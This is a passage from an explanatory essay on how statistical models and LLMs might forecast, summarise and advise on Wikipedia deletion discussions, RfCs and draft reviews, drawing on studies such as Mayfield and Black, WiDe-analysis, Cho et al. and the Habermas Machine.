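Mayfield and Black found that editors who cited narrow notability rules, such as the one for badminton players, were especially successful. One of the most consistently successful editors in the data, with a success rate above 90 per cent, voted early, linked to the relevant narrow rule and wrote little else. The "snowball clause", which editors cite to end a debate whose result is already obvious, had the highest success rate of any policy but changed the forecast least, because the outcome was already predictable by then. Success after citing a rule is therefore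 poor evidence that the citation persuaded anybody.

Studies disagree on whether citing the "Ignore all rules" policy helps a vote succeed. In a 2012 study of 588 AfDs, Elisabeth Joyce, Jacqueline Pike and Brian Butler found that "keep" votes citing the policy were more likely to succeed. Accounts of the study differ on whether "delete" votes citing it were too. Mayfield and Black found the reverse in a far larger collection, where the policy was mentioned 1,361 times. "Keep" votes that cited it succeeded 53.7 per cent of the time, against 64.0 per cent for all "keep" votes, and "delete" votes that cited it succeeded 12.2 percentage points less often than usual.

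The larger sample deserves more weight as a description, but it doesn't show that citing "Ignore all rules" makes an editor more likely to lose. On average the citation appeared in the 19th contribution, and late votes of every kind tend to lose in long arguments. An editor who cites the policy at that stage may already be losing on the ordinary rules. A model trained on these debates could learn to associate the phrase with losing, but a closer has to judge whether the editor gave a good reason for an exception.

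### More outcomes, more wikis and the first tests of LLMs

Deletion discussions can also end in a merge, a redirect or no consensus, so two labels are too few. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *WiDe-analysis*, collected 18,528 English AfDs from January 2023 to July 2024 and asked models to choose among eight outcomes. They fine-tuned several BERT-family models, continuing their training on examples of the task. They also prompted GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B with instructions, both with and without a few worked examples.

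| Model, votes visible | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "delete" | 54% | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned | 79% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 77% | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 8B, with examples | 75% | 0.35 |
| Llama 2 7B, with examples | 65% | 0.31 |

The first row follows from the make-up of the test set. For an outcome such as "merge", F1 combines the share of a model's "merge" answers that were right with the share of real merges it found. Macro F1 averages this over all eight outcomes, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. GPT-4o came within two points of the fine-tuned model on accuracy but fell well behind on macro F1, so it did worse mainly on the less common outcomes. These LLMs are now old, and the ranking is weak evidence of how a current one would perform.

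The best model predicted deletion well, with an F1 of 0.90, but scored only 0.34 on "no consensus", correctly predicting just 31 per cent of the discussions that closers had ended that way. Rarity cannot fully explain the low score, since merges were slightly rarer in the test set and scored 0.73. Masking the bolded votes lowered the scores for most outcomes but raised the score for "no consensus" to 0.39. Perhaps the visible votes make the model more likely to predict a clear outcome even when commenters are more hesitant than their votes suggest.

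A follow-up paper, *Wikipedia is Not a Dictionary, Delete!* (Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2025), added Spanish and Greek Wikipedia and three English-language sister projects (Wikidata, Wikinews and Wikiquote). It tested only small models. Masking the votes lowered the F1 of the best fully fine-tuned Spanish model only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.85, but lowered that of the best Greek one from 0.59 to 0.49. With the votes visible, a lighter method that learned from only 100 labelled discussions did better than these models in both languages. The Greek test set had only 83 discussions, so a few cases could change the Greek score noticeably.

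They also tested models trained on one project on discussions from another, after reducing the outcomes to "keep" and "delete". On Wikiquote discussions, a model trained on Wikiquote scored 0.94, while one trained on Wikipedia scored 0.07. The low score may partly reflect a mismatch in the data, but it is still a reason not to assume that a model trained on one community's decisions can reliably predict another's.

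A closer also needs to recognise which policy a comment relies on when the editor doesn't name it. Kaffee, Arora and Augenstein (2023), in *Why Should This Article Be Deleted?*, built a dataset by taking comments in which editors had linked to a policy and removing the links. One person familiar with Wikipedia then tried to identify the linked policy for 100 comments, choosing from 94 policies, and matched the editor's choice 55 per cent of the time. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke report 86 per cent accuracy for their best model on the most common policies from that dataset. Their 2024 paper describes 15 policies and their 2025 paper describes 10, but the scores are identical, so it is unclear which set of policies they are for. In the ten-policy version, notability accounts for 70 per cent of the comments, so always guessing it would give about 70 per cent accuracy.

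A more basic problem with the task is that the label is the first policy the editor linked to, and editors sometimes link to the wrong one, or to one of several that would apply. A model that predicts the link has learned how editors cite policies. The closer still has to judge whether the cited policy supports the argument.

Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tried to build the arguments into the forecast. They used a newer LLM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on six sets of debates, including 250 AfDs. They removed announcements of the result and turned each AfD into two statements for the model to judge, one giving the true outcome and one a false outcome. The model writes an argument from each participant's standpoint and marks it as supporting or attacking the proposed outcome, and a second model scores the argument's strength. A fixed formula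 then combines the scores with an initial estimate of the answer.

Across all six sets, this method was right 78.4 per cent of the time, against 74.4 per cent when the LLM answered directly. An older method, in which the model generates its own arguments for and against, was right about 65 per cent of the time. These averages cover very different kinds of debate, including those of the US Supreme Court. Even so, the contrast fits the rule that a closer should work from what the participants argued. The AfD statements covered only keep, delete, merge and redirect, and left out "no consensus", which earlier models had great difficulty predicting.

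### Whose decisions the model learns

All of these scores are measured against the recorded close, so a model gets credit for repeating a closer's mistake. Mayfield and Black describe a debate about a Canadian magician in which their model put the chance of deletion above 99 per cent well before the end. The administrator deleted the article, and editors later recreated it with more content. The deletion may have been right on the sources available at the time, but the forecast estimated only what the administrator would do.

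Participation is also concentrated in a small group. Of more than 161,000 editors in the same data, 1,218 made half of all contributions. Wang cites research showing that biographies of women are over-represented among deletion nominations. A model trained on AfDs learns from that skewed selection of articles, and no one could detect the skew from the closes alone.

A few administrators can close most deletion discussions. *Who Decides What Stays and Why?* (Gao and Ji, 2026) examines all 47,030 deletion cases on Chinese Wikipedia from 2020 to 2024. One administrator made 89.9 per cent of the substantive decisions in 2023, more than 17 a day, and two administrators made 86.5 per cent in 2024. Half the cases had two participants or fewer.

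The outcome of a discussion depended partly on who closed it. In 2020, deletion rates ranged from 53 per cent for one administrator to 90 per cent for another. Some of that gap may arise because closers chose different kinds of case. But when Gao and Ji compared closes with the votes in 5,920 cases, they found that the two dominant closers each overrode the majority about 7 per cent of the time, and tended to do so in opposite directions. When overriding voters, one closer was twice as likely to delete an article they wanted to keep as to keep one they wanted deleted, while the other was four times as likely to keep as to delete. Gao and Ji found no consistent bias against users of either traditional or simplified characters.

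A model trained on the closes of 2023 would therefore have learned mostly one volunteer's habits. Many of the explanations would also give it little to learn from, since 25.7 per cent of the deletions over the five years had no stated reason.

### Forecasting the radio station

The invented radio-station discussion had seven keeps, five deletes, two conflicting precedents and two defensible results, "no consensus" and "delete". A two-label model given the votes would probably lean towards "keep", without great confidence. If the closer recorded "no consensus", that forecast would count as correct, even though it rested partly on three comments that a closer has good grounds to discount and the model could not predict "no consensus". If the closer instead wrote a careful "delete", the forecast would count as wrong.

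If three more people write only that editors kept similar articles, the raw count becomes ten to five in favor of keeping, but the closer still has four substantive keeps against five substantive deletes. Mayfield and Black found that administrators almost never overruled a "keep" majority of four votes or more, so a model that had learned this pattern would now predict "keep" with near certainty. Anyone who knew that a forecast was deciding the case would know they could win by bringing in more votes, even without new arguments.

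The 2019 model could not use the details that ought to matter. It averaged all the comments together, which discarded who replied to whom, so it could not detect that nobody had answered the objection about the history book. Its input also left out the book and the article. A current LLM reading the full thread could follow the replies, and with a search tool it might find the book. But training it to match past closes would still reward it for predicting the administrator's decision, regardless of what it found.

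Precedent causes the most trouble, because the rule changed between the two earlier AfDs. In Mayfield and Black's data, which end in 2018, "keep" votes that cited the page on media notability moved the forecast by an average of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.06 for "delete" votes citing the same page. What the model had learned from those votes was out of date after the 2021 RfC on broadcasters. The rules for local high schools were also among the most successful for "keep" voters in the data, most of which predate the 2017 RfC on schools. Retraining helps only after enough discussions have been closed under the new rule, whereas a human closer can read the RfC on the day it ends.

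The labels also don't settle the keep side's other objection, that the deleted station was only a relay. One "keep" and one "delete" do not record whether the closers cared about that difference. A model could learn whether it mattered from many similar cases, but a precedent is usually contested because there are few similar cases or because their outcomes conflict.

Prediction is easier to justify in routine Articles for Deletion discussions. If six people have searched for sources and reported finding none, the forecast will match a sound judgment because there are no conflicting arguments to weigh. Success on thousands of such cases is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle the few that do involve conflicting arguments.

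### Forecasts as a prompt for review

Forecasts should not decide cases, but they may still help to check decisions. Mayfield and Black suggest that software could recommend a pause when an administrator is about to choose a "surprising" outcome, though they say it isn't obvious what should happen when the forecast and the administrator disagree. In their other paper, they call the deletion process "not amenable to automation or algorithmic decision-making", so they meant the software to assist administrators, not replace them.

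Volunteers could probably read every close that a model disagreed with. The English Wikipedia deletion discussions that Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke collected average about 33 a day. If a model disagreed with the closer in 6.5 per cent of cases, as the 2019 model did, it would flag about two closes a day.

Anyone using the flags would need to know that many flagged closes would be ones in which the administrator overruled a majority, which policy sometimes requires. A poor close that follows a thin majority, such as a plain "keep" for the radio station, would not be flagged. A flag is therefore a reason to read the closing statement, not evidence against the close. It would also be safer to show the forecast only after the administrator has written the statement, because an administrator who sees it first may prefer the result that avoids a flag.

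Patterns over many closes are more informative than single flags. The opposite leanings of the two Chinese administrators would be hard to spot in any one decision but clear over hundreds. However, if closers were compared with a model trained on the closes of 2023, the dominant closer would look normal and everyone else odd. Comparing each closer with the participants' votes, as Gao and Ji did, avoids that problem.

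Forecasts can also be useful before anyone closes a discussion. Jane Im and three colleagues studied 7,316 RfCs from 2011 to 2017 and interviewed ten of the most frequent closers. About a third of the RfCs had gone stale, with neither a formal close nor an informal agreement. According to MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, the main causes included unclear or biased opening questions, excessive bickering and a lack of interest from outside editors. The team trained a model to predict which RfCs would stall, using more than 60 features such as the discussion's length and the participants' experience. It was right 75 per cent of the time. Schaffhauser (2018) notes in *Predictive Model Identifies Wikipedia Arguments that Will Never Get Resolved* that this is only 8 percentage points better than predicting that every RfC would be resolved.

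That is a modest gain, but the model's errors would do little harm. The researchers imagined editors using the warning to advertise a struggling RfC more widely, so a false alarm would lead to a few unnecessary invitations.

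## AI summaries of disputes

An outside editor asked to help with a stalled RfC has to read it first, and some RfCs run to hundreds of comments. A good summary would let more people join in and would help the closer, who has to set out the arguments in the close anyway. Whoever writes the summary chooses which arguments to mention, and people who read only the summary cannot weigh the rest. Giving this task to an AI therefore carries some risk, though it seems the safest of the closer's tasks to hand over because a summary doesn't settle the dispute.

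### Summarising a discussion piece by piece

Before LLMs could summarise discussions, *Wikum* (Zhang, Verou and Karger, 2017) described a tool that divides the task among many people. An editor picks a few related comments, usually one comment and its replies, and writes a short summary that replaces them on the screen. Other editors later combine several of these summaries into one, and they continue until one short text covers the whole discussion. Readers start from that text and click to expand any part of it, down to the original comments.

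This sounds like a lot of extra reading, but the total is modest. Suppose every summary is a fifth as long as the text it covers. Editors read the original W words, then W/5 words of summaries, then W/25 words of summaries of summaries, and so on:

W + W/5 + W/25 + … = 5W/4

To summarize a discussion of W words, people read 5W/4 words and write a fifth as many, or W/4. For a discussion of 10,000 words, that is about 12,500 words of reading and 2,500 of writing, divided among however many people want to help.

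Wikum limits each summary to 250 words or half the length of the original, whichever is shorter. Editors can quote a comment or cite it with a link, which keeps the summary close to what people wrote. The software also highlights sentences it rates as important, but Zhang and colleagues chose not to let editors copy them into the summary with one click because they feared this would produce poor summaries.

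In a test of Wikum, 20 people in three groups took 20-minute turns summarising online discussions of about 7,500 words. Each group worked on one discussion in Wikum and another in Google Docs. All three groups finished in Wikum, but none did in Google Docs. There, 12 of the 20 people only added to the growing summary because they were reluctant to edit what others had written. The remaining text shrank by 52 words a minute in Wikum and by 36 in Google Docs. MIT News reports that in a second test, Wikum's readers finished much faster and recalled the points more accurately.

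The completed summaries took each group at least two hours in total. A closer could read the same discussion in under 40 minutes, and has to read all of it anyway. Summarising is therefore worthwhile mainly when many people will want an overview. Wikimedia's *Supporting deliberation and resolution on Wikipedia*, a research project page, describes a plan to try Wikum on RfCs, perhaps with junior editors summarising small threads and senior ones approving their work. The only result it lists is Im and colleagues' study of stalled RfCs, which was not a trial with closers.

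An LLM can write all these summaries in minutes, which removes most of the work. It also removes a safeguard, because in Wikum whoever wrote a summary had read the comments beneath it.

### What 14 Wikipedians wanted

Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2025), in *Towards Insider Summarization for Mediation Instead of Moderation*, asked experienced editors what a dispute summary should contain. They interviewed 14 Wikipedians, half of them administrators, for 70 minutes to two hours each. Each participant chose a real dispute from an article's talk page, read it while thinking aloud, and wrote a summary for other Wikipedians. The researchers then showed them ChatGPT 3.5's summary of the same dispute.

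Six participants chose an argument about the barber paradox, a puzzle in logic. Five chose a dispute over whether French is an official language of Vatican City, and three chose one over the article about 29 February. As soon as they began reading, all 14 checked who had written each comment. Ten said they would open every link, and nine said they would look at the editors' user pages.

The participants found four things missing from the model's summaries. The first was policy. One administrator said the summary failed because it did not account for the policies and reliable sources that editors had invoked. Participants also wanted an evaluation of the sources. The summary of the French dispute listed three sources, but another administrator said he would have added that one of them, French Wikipedia, is not reliable. A third administrator said the tone of the exchange was missing and thought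 this could mislead readers. Others wanted to know how the discussion had ended and whether anything remained unresolved.

The summaries in the paper's appendix show a more serious gap. The editor arguing for French turned out to be a sock puppet, a deceptive extra account. Four of the five people who summarised that dispute said so, but the model presented the editor's case without mentioning it. Closers discount such comments, so someone relying on the model's summary could misjudge the whole discussion. The model's summary of the 29 February dispute also left out that editors had repeatedly undone each other's changes, which all three human summaries mentioned.

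These omissions are weak evidence of what a current LLM can do. ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, and Cho and colleagues deliberately gave it little guidance about Wikipedia. Their prompt included the article text and the discussion, with instructions to identify the dispute and "be very concise". Those instructions did little to prompt the model to report how the dispute ended. The study is better evidence of what Wikipedians look for.

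Even so, people's own summaries don't give a model a single right answer to match. Of the six people who summarised the barber paradox dispute, one wrote that the editors had reached a compromise and another that they had reached a consensus that pleased both parties. A third wrote that the unregistered editor still thought something was missing, and a fourth that this editor's last request had gone unanswered. They even disagreed about a matter of fact, with one writing that the disputed addition had no source and another that it cited an educational institution.

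Participants also disagreed about whether summaries should name editors. Some argued that who makes an argument matters on Wikipedia, and that "one editor argues" hides useful information. Others feared that readers would react to a familiar name instead of the point, or that the people named would resent small inaccuracies in how they were portrayed. Names also help a closer check whether five comments came from five people.

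Eleven of the 14 participants saw potential value in AI summaries. They expected the summaries to help them grasp a discussion faster, notice points they might have missed, and decide whether to take part. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in AI may have been more likely to volunteer, so the share among all editors could well be lower. Some participants preferred their own summaries for readers who were established editors, while one praised the model's for going "straight to the facts". Another suggested offering two versions.

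From the interviews, the researchers drew up recommendations for what an LLM's summary should contain:

| Recommendation | Elements |
|---|---|
| Always include | Editors' arguments |
| Usually include | Sources cited and links to them, evaluation of sources, rule violations and who committed them, how the discussion ended |
| Optional | Topic, supporting details, who enforced the rules, formatting, dates and times |
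| Leave to the reader's preference | Usernames, information from user pages |
| Avoid | Judgement of arguments, editors' behaviour, evaluation of the outcome |

The list of things to avoid includes behaviour, even though participants complained that the model had left out the tone. The recommendation is still sensible because participants disagreed about the tone. One reader of the 29 February dispute thought everybody had been civil, while another called one of the editors "mean". A summary can mention that someone received a warning for incivility without including a judgment of their behaviour.

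### Evaluating sources without judging arguments

The recommendations also call for summaries that evaluate sources but do not judge arguments. This distinction works when a settled rule decides the question. For example, Wikipedia does not accept its own French edition as a reliable source, so a summary that notes this is applying a rule any experienced editor would recognise.

It fails when editors are arguing about the source itself. In the French dispute, a Vatican news site described French as "an official diplomatic language", and the editors disagreed about whether that made it an official language. Anyone who evaluates how well this source supports the claim has decided the argument. The problem is worse in deletion discussions, which are often almost entirely about the quality of sources. In the invented radio-station case, saying that the newspaper feature is mostly the station's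 own publicity evaluates a source, but it is also half the case for deletion.

Most of the participants who evaluated sources in their French summaries avoided this by reporting only what the editors had said about the sources. One instead wrote that the editor had lost credibility by citing Wikipedia. A more workable distinction is therefore between reporting an evaluation and making one. A summary of the radio-station discussion could say that the five delete commenters thought the feature came mostly from publicity, that one keep commenter replied that the reporter had also interviewed former staff, and that nobody answered the objection about the history book. Readers can check each of these statements against the page.

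The statement about the book is accurate, but it still helps the delete side. Leaving it out would help the keep side and withhold something the closer needs to know. It is probably fairest to include the statement and say when the objection appeared, since an objection posted an hour before the discussion closed means less than one that stood unanswered for five days.

Attribution does not help when every participant has missed a flaw. Suppose the radio station's owner also owns the newspaper, and nobody in the discussion has noticed. A model that includes this in its summary adds an argument and presents it as part of the record. A participant in Cho and colleagues' study did something similar when summarizing the French dispute. He added the question of what counts as an official language because he felt the editors had not properly addressed it. His point was good, but it belonged in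 a comment, where the editors could have replied.

### Minority views in large discussions

A summary of a dispute among four people can cover everybody's opinion, but a summary for 200 people has to combine opinions, and the less common ones may disappear. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, using written opinions and ratings. They asked 3,000 people in the United States for their opinions, 300 on each of ten questions, such as tipping, tariffs and whether to accept more refugees. Five LLMs then produced 750 summaries of different samples of these opinions.

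Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion of their own on one of the questions, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

- representativeness, or how far the summary reflected the rater's own view;
- informativeness, or how much useful information it gave;
- neutrality, or whether it was balanced;
- policy approval, or whether the rater would want policymakers to use it.

Zhu and colleagues also asked LLMs to rate the same material as the people had. The LLMs' ratings correlated only weakly with the human ratings, with no LLM judge exceeding 0.4 on any dimension, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The researchers then trained a much smaller model on the human ratings, and its correlation averaged about 0.48, against roughly 0.20 for the best LLM judge. Some of the disagreement may come from the raters, since two people with the same opinion can score a summary differently,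 so even a good judge could not reach 1.

The small model scored summaries by 18 LLMs. Averaged over the four dimensions, the scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. They rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. Newer models have overtaken those tested, so the ranking matters less than the pattern in who was represented.

To study that pattern, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. All the models represented people who said yes less well than they represented everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on the tariff question, about as large as the difference between the best and worst models' overall scores. It was about 0.02 on a more open question about how AI had changed people's lives. Zhu and colleagues think the tariff gap was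 larger because fewer people answering that question considered themselves a minority, which made their views easier to overlook.

These gaps are small, and they were measured with a scoring model whose scores agree only moderately with people's. The prompt was also just for "an overall summary", with percentages for any statistics, and included no instruction to cover minority views. Better instructions might narrow the gaps. The study's introduction lists sensitivity to the order of the opinions among the findings, but its detailed results do not establish such an effect.

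A summary that leaves out a minority view could be worse for a Wikipedia closer than for someone reading survey results. Survey respondents don't reply to each other and their opinions count equally, but one editor's argument can decide a deletion discussion. If ten editors write that a subject is obviously important and one shows that all the coverage came from press releases, a summary that gives each view space according to its number of supporters would mention the press releases only briefly. Percentages would make this worse by drawing attention to a vote count taken before the closer has discounted any comments.

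LLM judges agree only weakly with people, so it is also risky to check one model's summary with another. Commenters are best placed to say whether a summary represents what they wrote.

### Statements written to win agreement

Google DeepMind designed the Habermas Machine to take in a group's opinions and find a short statement that the group will endorse, although the result looks like a summary. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of five.

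Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One LLM generates many candidate statements for the group. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the candidates. The system then uses these predicted rankings to run a simulated election that weights everyone equally. The voting rule prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote and causing a popular statement to lose.

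The participants then rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner, again in private. The system uses the criticisms to generate revised statements, and the group votes again. Finally, participants choose between the original and revised winners. They preferred the revised one 64 to 68 per cent of the time.

For the main comparison, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but people endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators were not professionals, and this comparison did not include a round of criticism.

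Critics object to the goal more than to the result. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of them. Of these, Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not want discussion structured towards consensus as its goal. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what to optimise and how to combine people's preferences builds in a particular view of what deliberation should achieve. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the procedure "a very controlled form of deliberation" because participants never deal with each other directly. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on.

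Volpe's objection has a practical counterpart on Wikipedia, where a closer can, and sometimes must, record "no consensus". The machine always returns the statement that wins its election, even if the group remains deeply divided.

### Why a compromise is a poor record

Given the 12 comments about the radio station, such a system might produce a strong candidate like "The station matters to its region, and the article should stay for now while editors look for better sources." Most of the group might endorse this statement, since it keeps the article but accepts the delete side's point that the sources are weak. But nobody in the discussion proposed those terms, so a closer who announced them as the outcome would be casting a supervote.

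An accurate record would report the split over the sources and the unanswered objection to the book, and it might please nobody. Readers can check the record against the comments, but they can judge the compromise only by whether people accept it, and people may accept it because it leaves out a fact that embarrasses both sides.

Tessler and colleagues' results show that endorsement does not guarantee accuracy. The 155 outsiders who rated the statements found the machine's clearer and more informative than the human mediators', and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements fairly summarised the opinions or included the minority's view. The machine does not check facts, so a false claim that several people share can end up in the group's statement.

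The AI's first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, matching their 29 per cent share of the group, and the weight rose to 0.36 after the round of criticism. These weights come from a measure of where each text fell between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposition. Such weighting may well be what a good compromise needs, but a closer weighs a minority's arguments by their basis in policy, whatever its share of the group.

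Responding to the worry about forced agreement, Tessler and colleagues say that a group statement need not express a single view. It can describe a range of opinions, and people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". The winning statement will therefore sometimes be an accurate record. But the system selects it for predicted approval, so the procedure does not favour an accurate statement when a vaguer one would be more popular.

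A model can be instructed either to summarise a discussion or to propose a compromise. Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles (2025), in *From Divergence to Consensus*, gave LLM facilitators separate instructions for each task, though both tasks served to produce the next proposal for the group to accept. On Wikipedia, a model could reasonably offer a compromise while the discussion is open if it labels the text as a proposal, but the same text in a summary would misreport what people had said.

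### Posting a summary before the close

Most of the benefits that Cho and colleagues' participants hoped for depend on having the summary while a discussion is still open. One objection to this is that the summary will steer the discussion. People who arrive late will respond to the points it includes and neglect the rest. If it shows opinion leaning towards deletion, some may vote with the apparent majority and others may not bother to comment. The closer would then find a consensus that the summary had helped to create.

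One of the 14 Wikipedians described this influence as an advantage, saying that a summary would "guide my own thinking" about what deserved attention. The Habermas Machine experiments suggest that such texts can change minds. After people worked with the machine, agreement within their groups grew by about eight percentage points, measured as the gap between the percentages of the group on each side of a question. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. When views shifted, they moved more often towards the majority.

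This evidence is indirect because those statements were designed to attract agreement, and the participants also criticised and ranked them. A plain summary might have less effect. Tessler and colleagues also found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the direction in which groups moved. This is somewhat reassuring about slanted wording, but a bias too small for the study to detect could still matter in a close discussion.

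Supporters can reply that a long discussion without a summary also steers people. A participant in Cho and colleagues' study pointed out that readers pay undue attention to certain users and to whatever comes first and last. Long discussions also discourage neutral outsiders, which leaves the decision to whoever is willing to argue longest. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a wider form of this problem, a three-way trade-off between broad participation, meaningful deliberation and equal influence. A summary that brings in ten new readers may make a discussion fairer even if it slightly influences each of them.

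Participants can correct a summary while the discussion is open. An editor whose argument is missing can say so the same day, whereas after the close the only remedy is a challenge. Results from the Habermas Machine give some support to this approach, because minority opinions gained weight after people criticised the first draft. But correction works only if the people left out come back to read the summary, and many will not.

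The objection is strongest against summaries that report a vote count or predict a result, because those give newcomers a side to join. It is much weaker against a summary that lists the arguments with links to the comments, says when it was written and invites corrections. Even a careful summary goes out of date when someone finds a new source late in the discussion, so somebody has to update or remove it. On the English Wikipedia, other editors might also collapse an obviously AI-written summary under the 2024 consensus on chatbot comments.

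Giving the summary only to the closer would keep it from influencing the participants, but not the person who writes the result. If the model had overlooked the sock puppet in the French dispute, a closer who skimmed the page might have missed it too, and no participant would have seen the summary in time to object.

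## When ChatGPT explained Wikipedia's policies

ChatGPT's summaries of talk-page disputes mostly left out policy. In July 2025, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales asked ChatGPT about policy directly to find out why reviewers kept turning down a draft article. Wales thought the answer was pretty good, but other editors found it full of mistakes, including at least one that contradicted an explicit Wikipedia rule.

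### A draft declined four times

New editors can submit a draft to Articles for creation, where volunteers check it before it joins the encyclopedia. Over five years, four reviewers declined a draft about Howard Ellis Cox Jr. with identical wording from a template, according to Smallbones, Bri and Kolbe's *US Congress probes, mayor whitewashed, AI stinks* (2025).

404 Media's *Jimmy Wales Says Wikipedia Could Use AI* describes how Wales responded to a message rejecting a draft. He could not tell what the rejection referred to, so he gave the page to ChatGPT and asked for advice. He compared the message to "Computer says no", a British comedy catchphrase about an unhelpful clerk, although a person had sent it using a script that inserts standard replies. On his own talk page, he suggested improving the script to give newcomers specific advice instead of a template. Wales accepted that a considered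 reply from a person would be better still, but said that volunteers handling so many drafts could not reasonably find the time.

His complaint is reasonable, because whoever had tried to improve the draft and resubmitted it could not tell from the identical reply whether the changes had helped. Wikipedia also has fewer visitors to recruit as new editors. The Signpost cites data from the web analytics firm Similarweb showing that monthly visits fell 23 per cent between 2022 and 2025.

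The proposal was also narrower than some reactions implied. Wales wanted a model to advise the author, while a person still decided whether to accept the draft. In June 2026 he told the news agency AFP that Wikipedia does not trust AI enough to give it a direct role in editing articles (TechCentral.ie, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, 2026).

If Wales could not tell from the template what the reviewers had objected to, ChatGPT could not either. It could only produce its own objections to the draft, which a newcomer would naturally read as the reviewers' reasons. A better model would not have fixed this weakness in the test. It would be safer for the reviewer to pick the specific problem and for the model to explain it.

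### What the answer got wrong

ChatGPT recommended press releases from Harvard Business School as sources for parts of the article. This advice was wrong for a draft that needed to show independent coverage. Wikipedia's rules class press releases as non-independent, so they cannot help to show notability, however many an author adds. Editors do sometimes accept an organisation's own statement for a plain fact, such as the date of an appointment.

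The answer also suggested citing a source that was not in the draft. This could be useful, since a thin draft often needs new sources. But Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires a source to support the particular statement it is attached to, and somebody has to read the source to check. A title supplied by a chatbot does not meet this requirement. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* (2025), a summary of the same report, changed this to "non-existent sources", a more serious charge than 404 Media's, which was only that the draft did not include the source.

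The broadest complaint was that ChatGPT had confused notability, verifiability and due weight. Newcomers often run these together as well, because all three rules involve sources. They settle different questions, as the invented radio station shows:

| Rule | Question it settles | Example for the station |
|---|---|---|
| Notability | May the subject have its own article? | Have independent writers covered the station in depth? |
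| Verifiability | Can readers check a statement? | Does a source give the year it went on air? |
| Due weight | How much space does each view deserve? | Should one listener's complaint fill half the article? |

A licensing register could verify the station's frequency and owner, but it would not show that the station is notable. An author whose draft fails on notability but who hears only that it "needs better citations" might therefore add twenty references for dates and frequencies and get the same rejection. Due weight applies only once there is an article in which to balance the views.

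### Advice that is wrong one time in twenty

One editor objected that newcomers might believe the advice reflected Wikipedia's policies. If it was wrong even 5 per cent of the time, they would learn a skewed version of those policies and might repeat it on other pages.

The editor did not specify 5 per cent of what, and it makes a large difference. If one note in twenty contains an error, most newcomers will never see one. If each note makes ten separate points, and each point has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in a note is

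1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or about two notes in five.

Experienced editors can allow for this. Those interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) said that LLM output often violated core policies and that they revised it intensively before using any. A newcomer with a declined draft is less able to do so, because they are asking for advice about rules they don't know. Even Wales, after more than two decades with the project, saw nothing badly wrong with the answer.

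A newcomer who receives a template at least knows that they are still uninformed. Wrong advice can lead the same person to collect press releases, and another volunteer then has to spend time declining the draft again. The comparison is incomplete, however, because nobody measured how often human reviewers give newcomers bad advice, and it rests on one answer about one draft. A commenter on Slashdot guessed that the test had been naive and that ChatGPT would have given useful feedback if it had been given the policy documents. The suggestion is reasonable, and researchers had already tested something close to it.

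### Supplying the written rule

*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LLMs could apply Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy. It used a public collection of sentence pairs from edits made between 2004 and 2019. Each pair has a sentence that an editor considered biased and the same editor's rewrite. The models had to label 300 sentences as "biased" or "neutral". Half were originals and half were rewrites, so guessing would be right half the time.

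The researchers varied the instructions. Some prompts contained no Wikipedia rules, some quoted the neutrality policy's main points, and some focused on the kinds of biased language found in the collection. Each version ran with and without ten examples of editors' decisions on the same topic. Part of the results:

| Prompt | ChatGPT 3.5 | Mistral-Medium | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Wikipedia rules | 57% | 57% | 59% |
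| Neutrality policy | 53% | 60% | 63% |
| Neutrality policy and ten examples | 55% | 57% | 59% |

Each figure has a standard error of about three percentage points, and the differences between prompts were not statistically significant for any model. Average accuracy across all combinations was 58 per cent. The best result, 64 per cent, came from GPT-4 with 20 examples and model-written explanations of them, but it was not significantly different from the 63 per cent in the table.

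The models also leaned in different directions. ChatGPT 3.5 called 83 per cent of the sentences biased without examples and 59 per cent with them, but the examples did not make it more accurate. Mistral-Medium erred towards "neutral", while GPT-4 erred about equally in both directions. An editor who consulted only one of these models would have taken on its leaning without knowing it.

Many of the errors occurred because the models reacted to single words. One sentence reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 labelled it biased for stating an opinion as fact, but the sentence attributed the opinion to the advertisement, as the policy requires. This mistake would matter a great deal in a close, because an account of a dispute consists largely of opinions attributed to other people. The models did worse when a biased sentence contained no conspicuous adjective.

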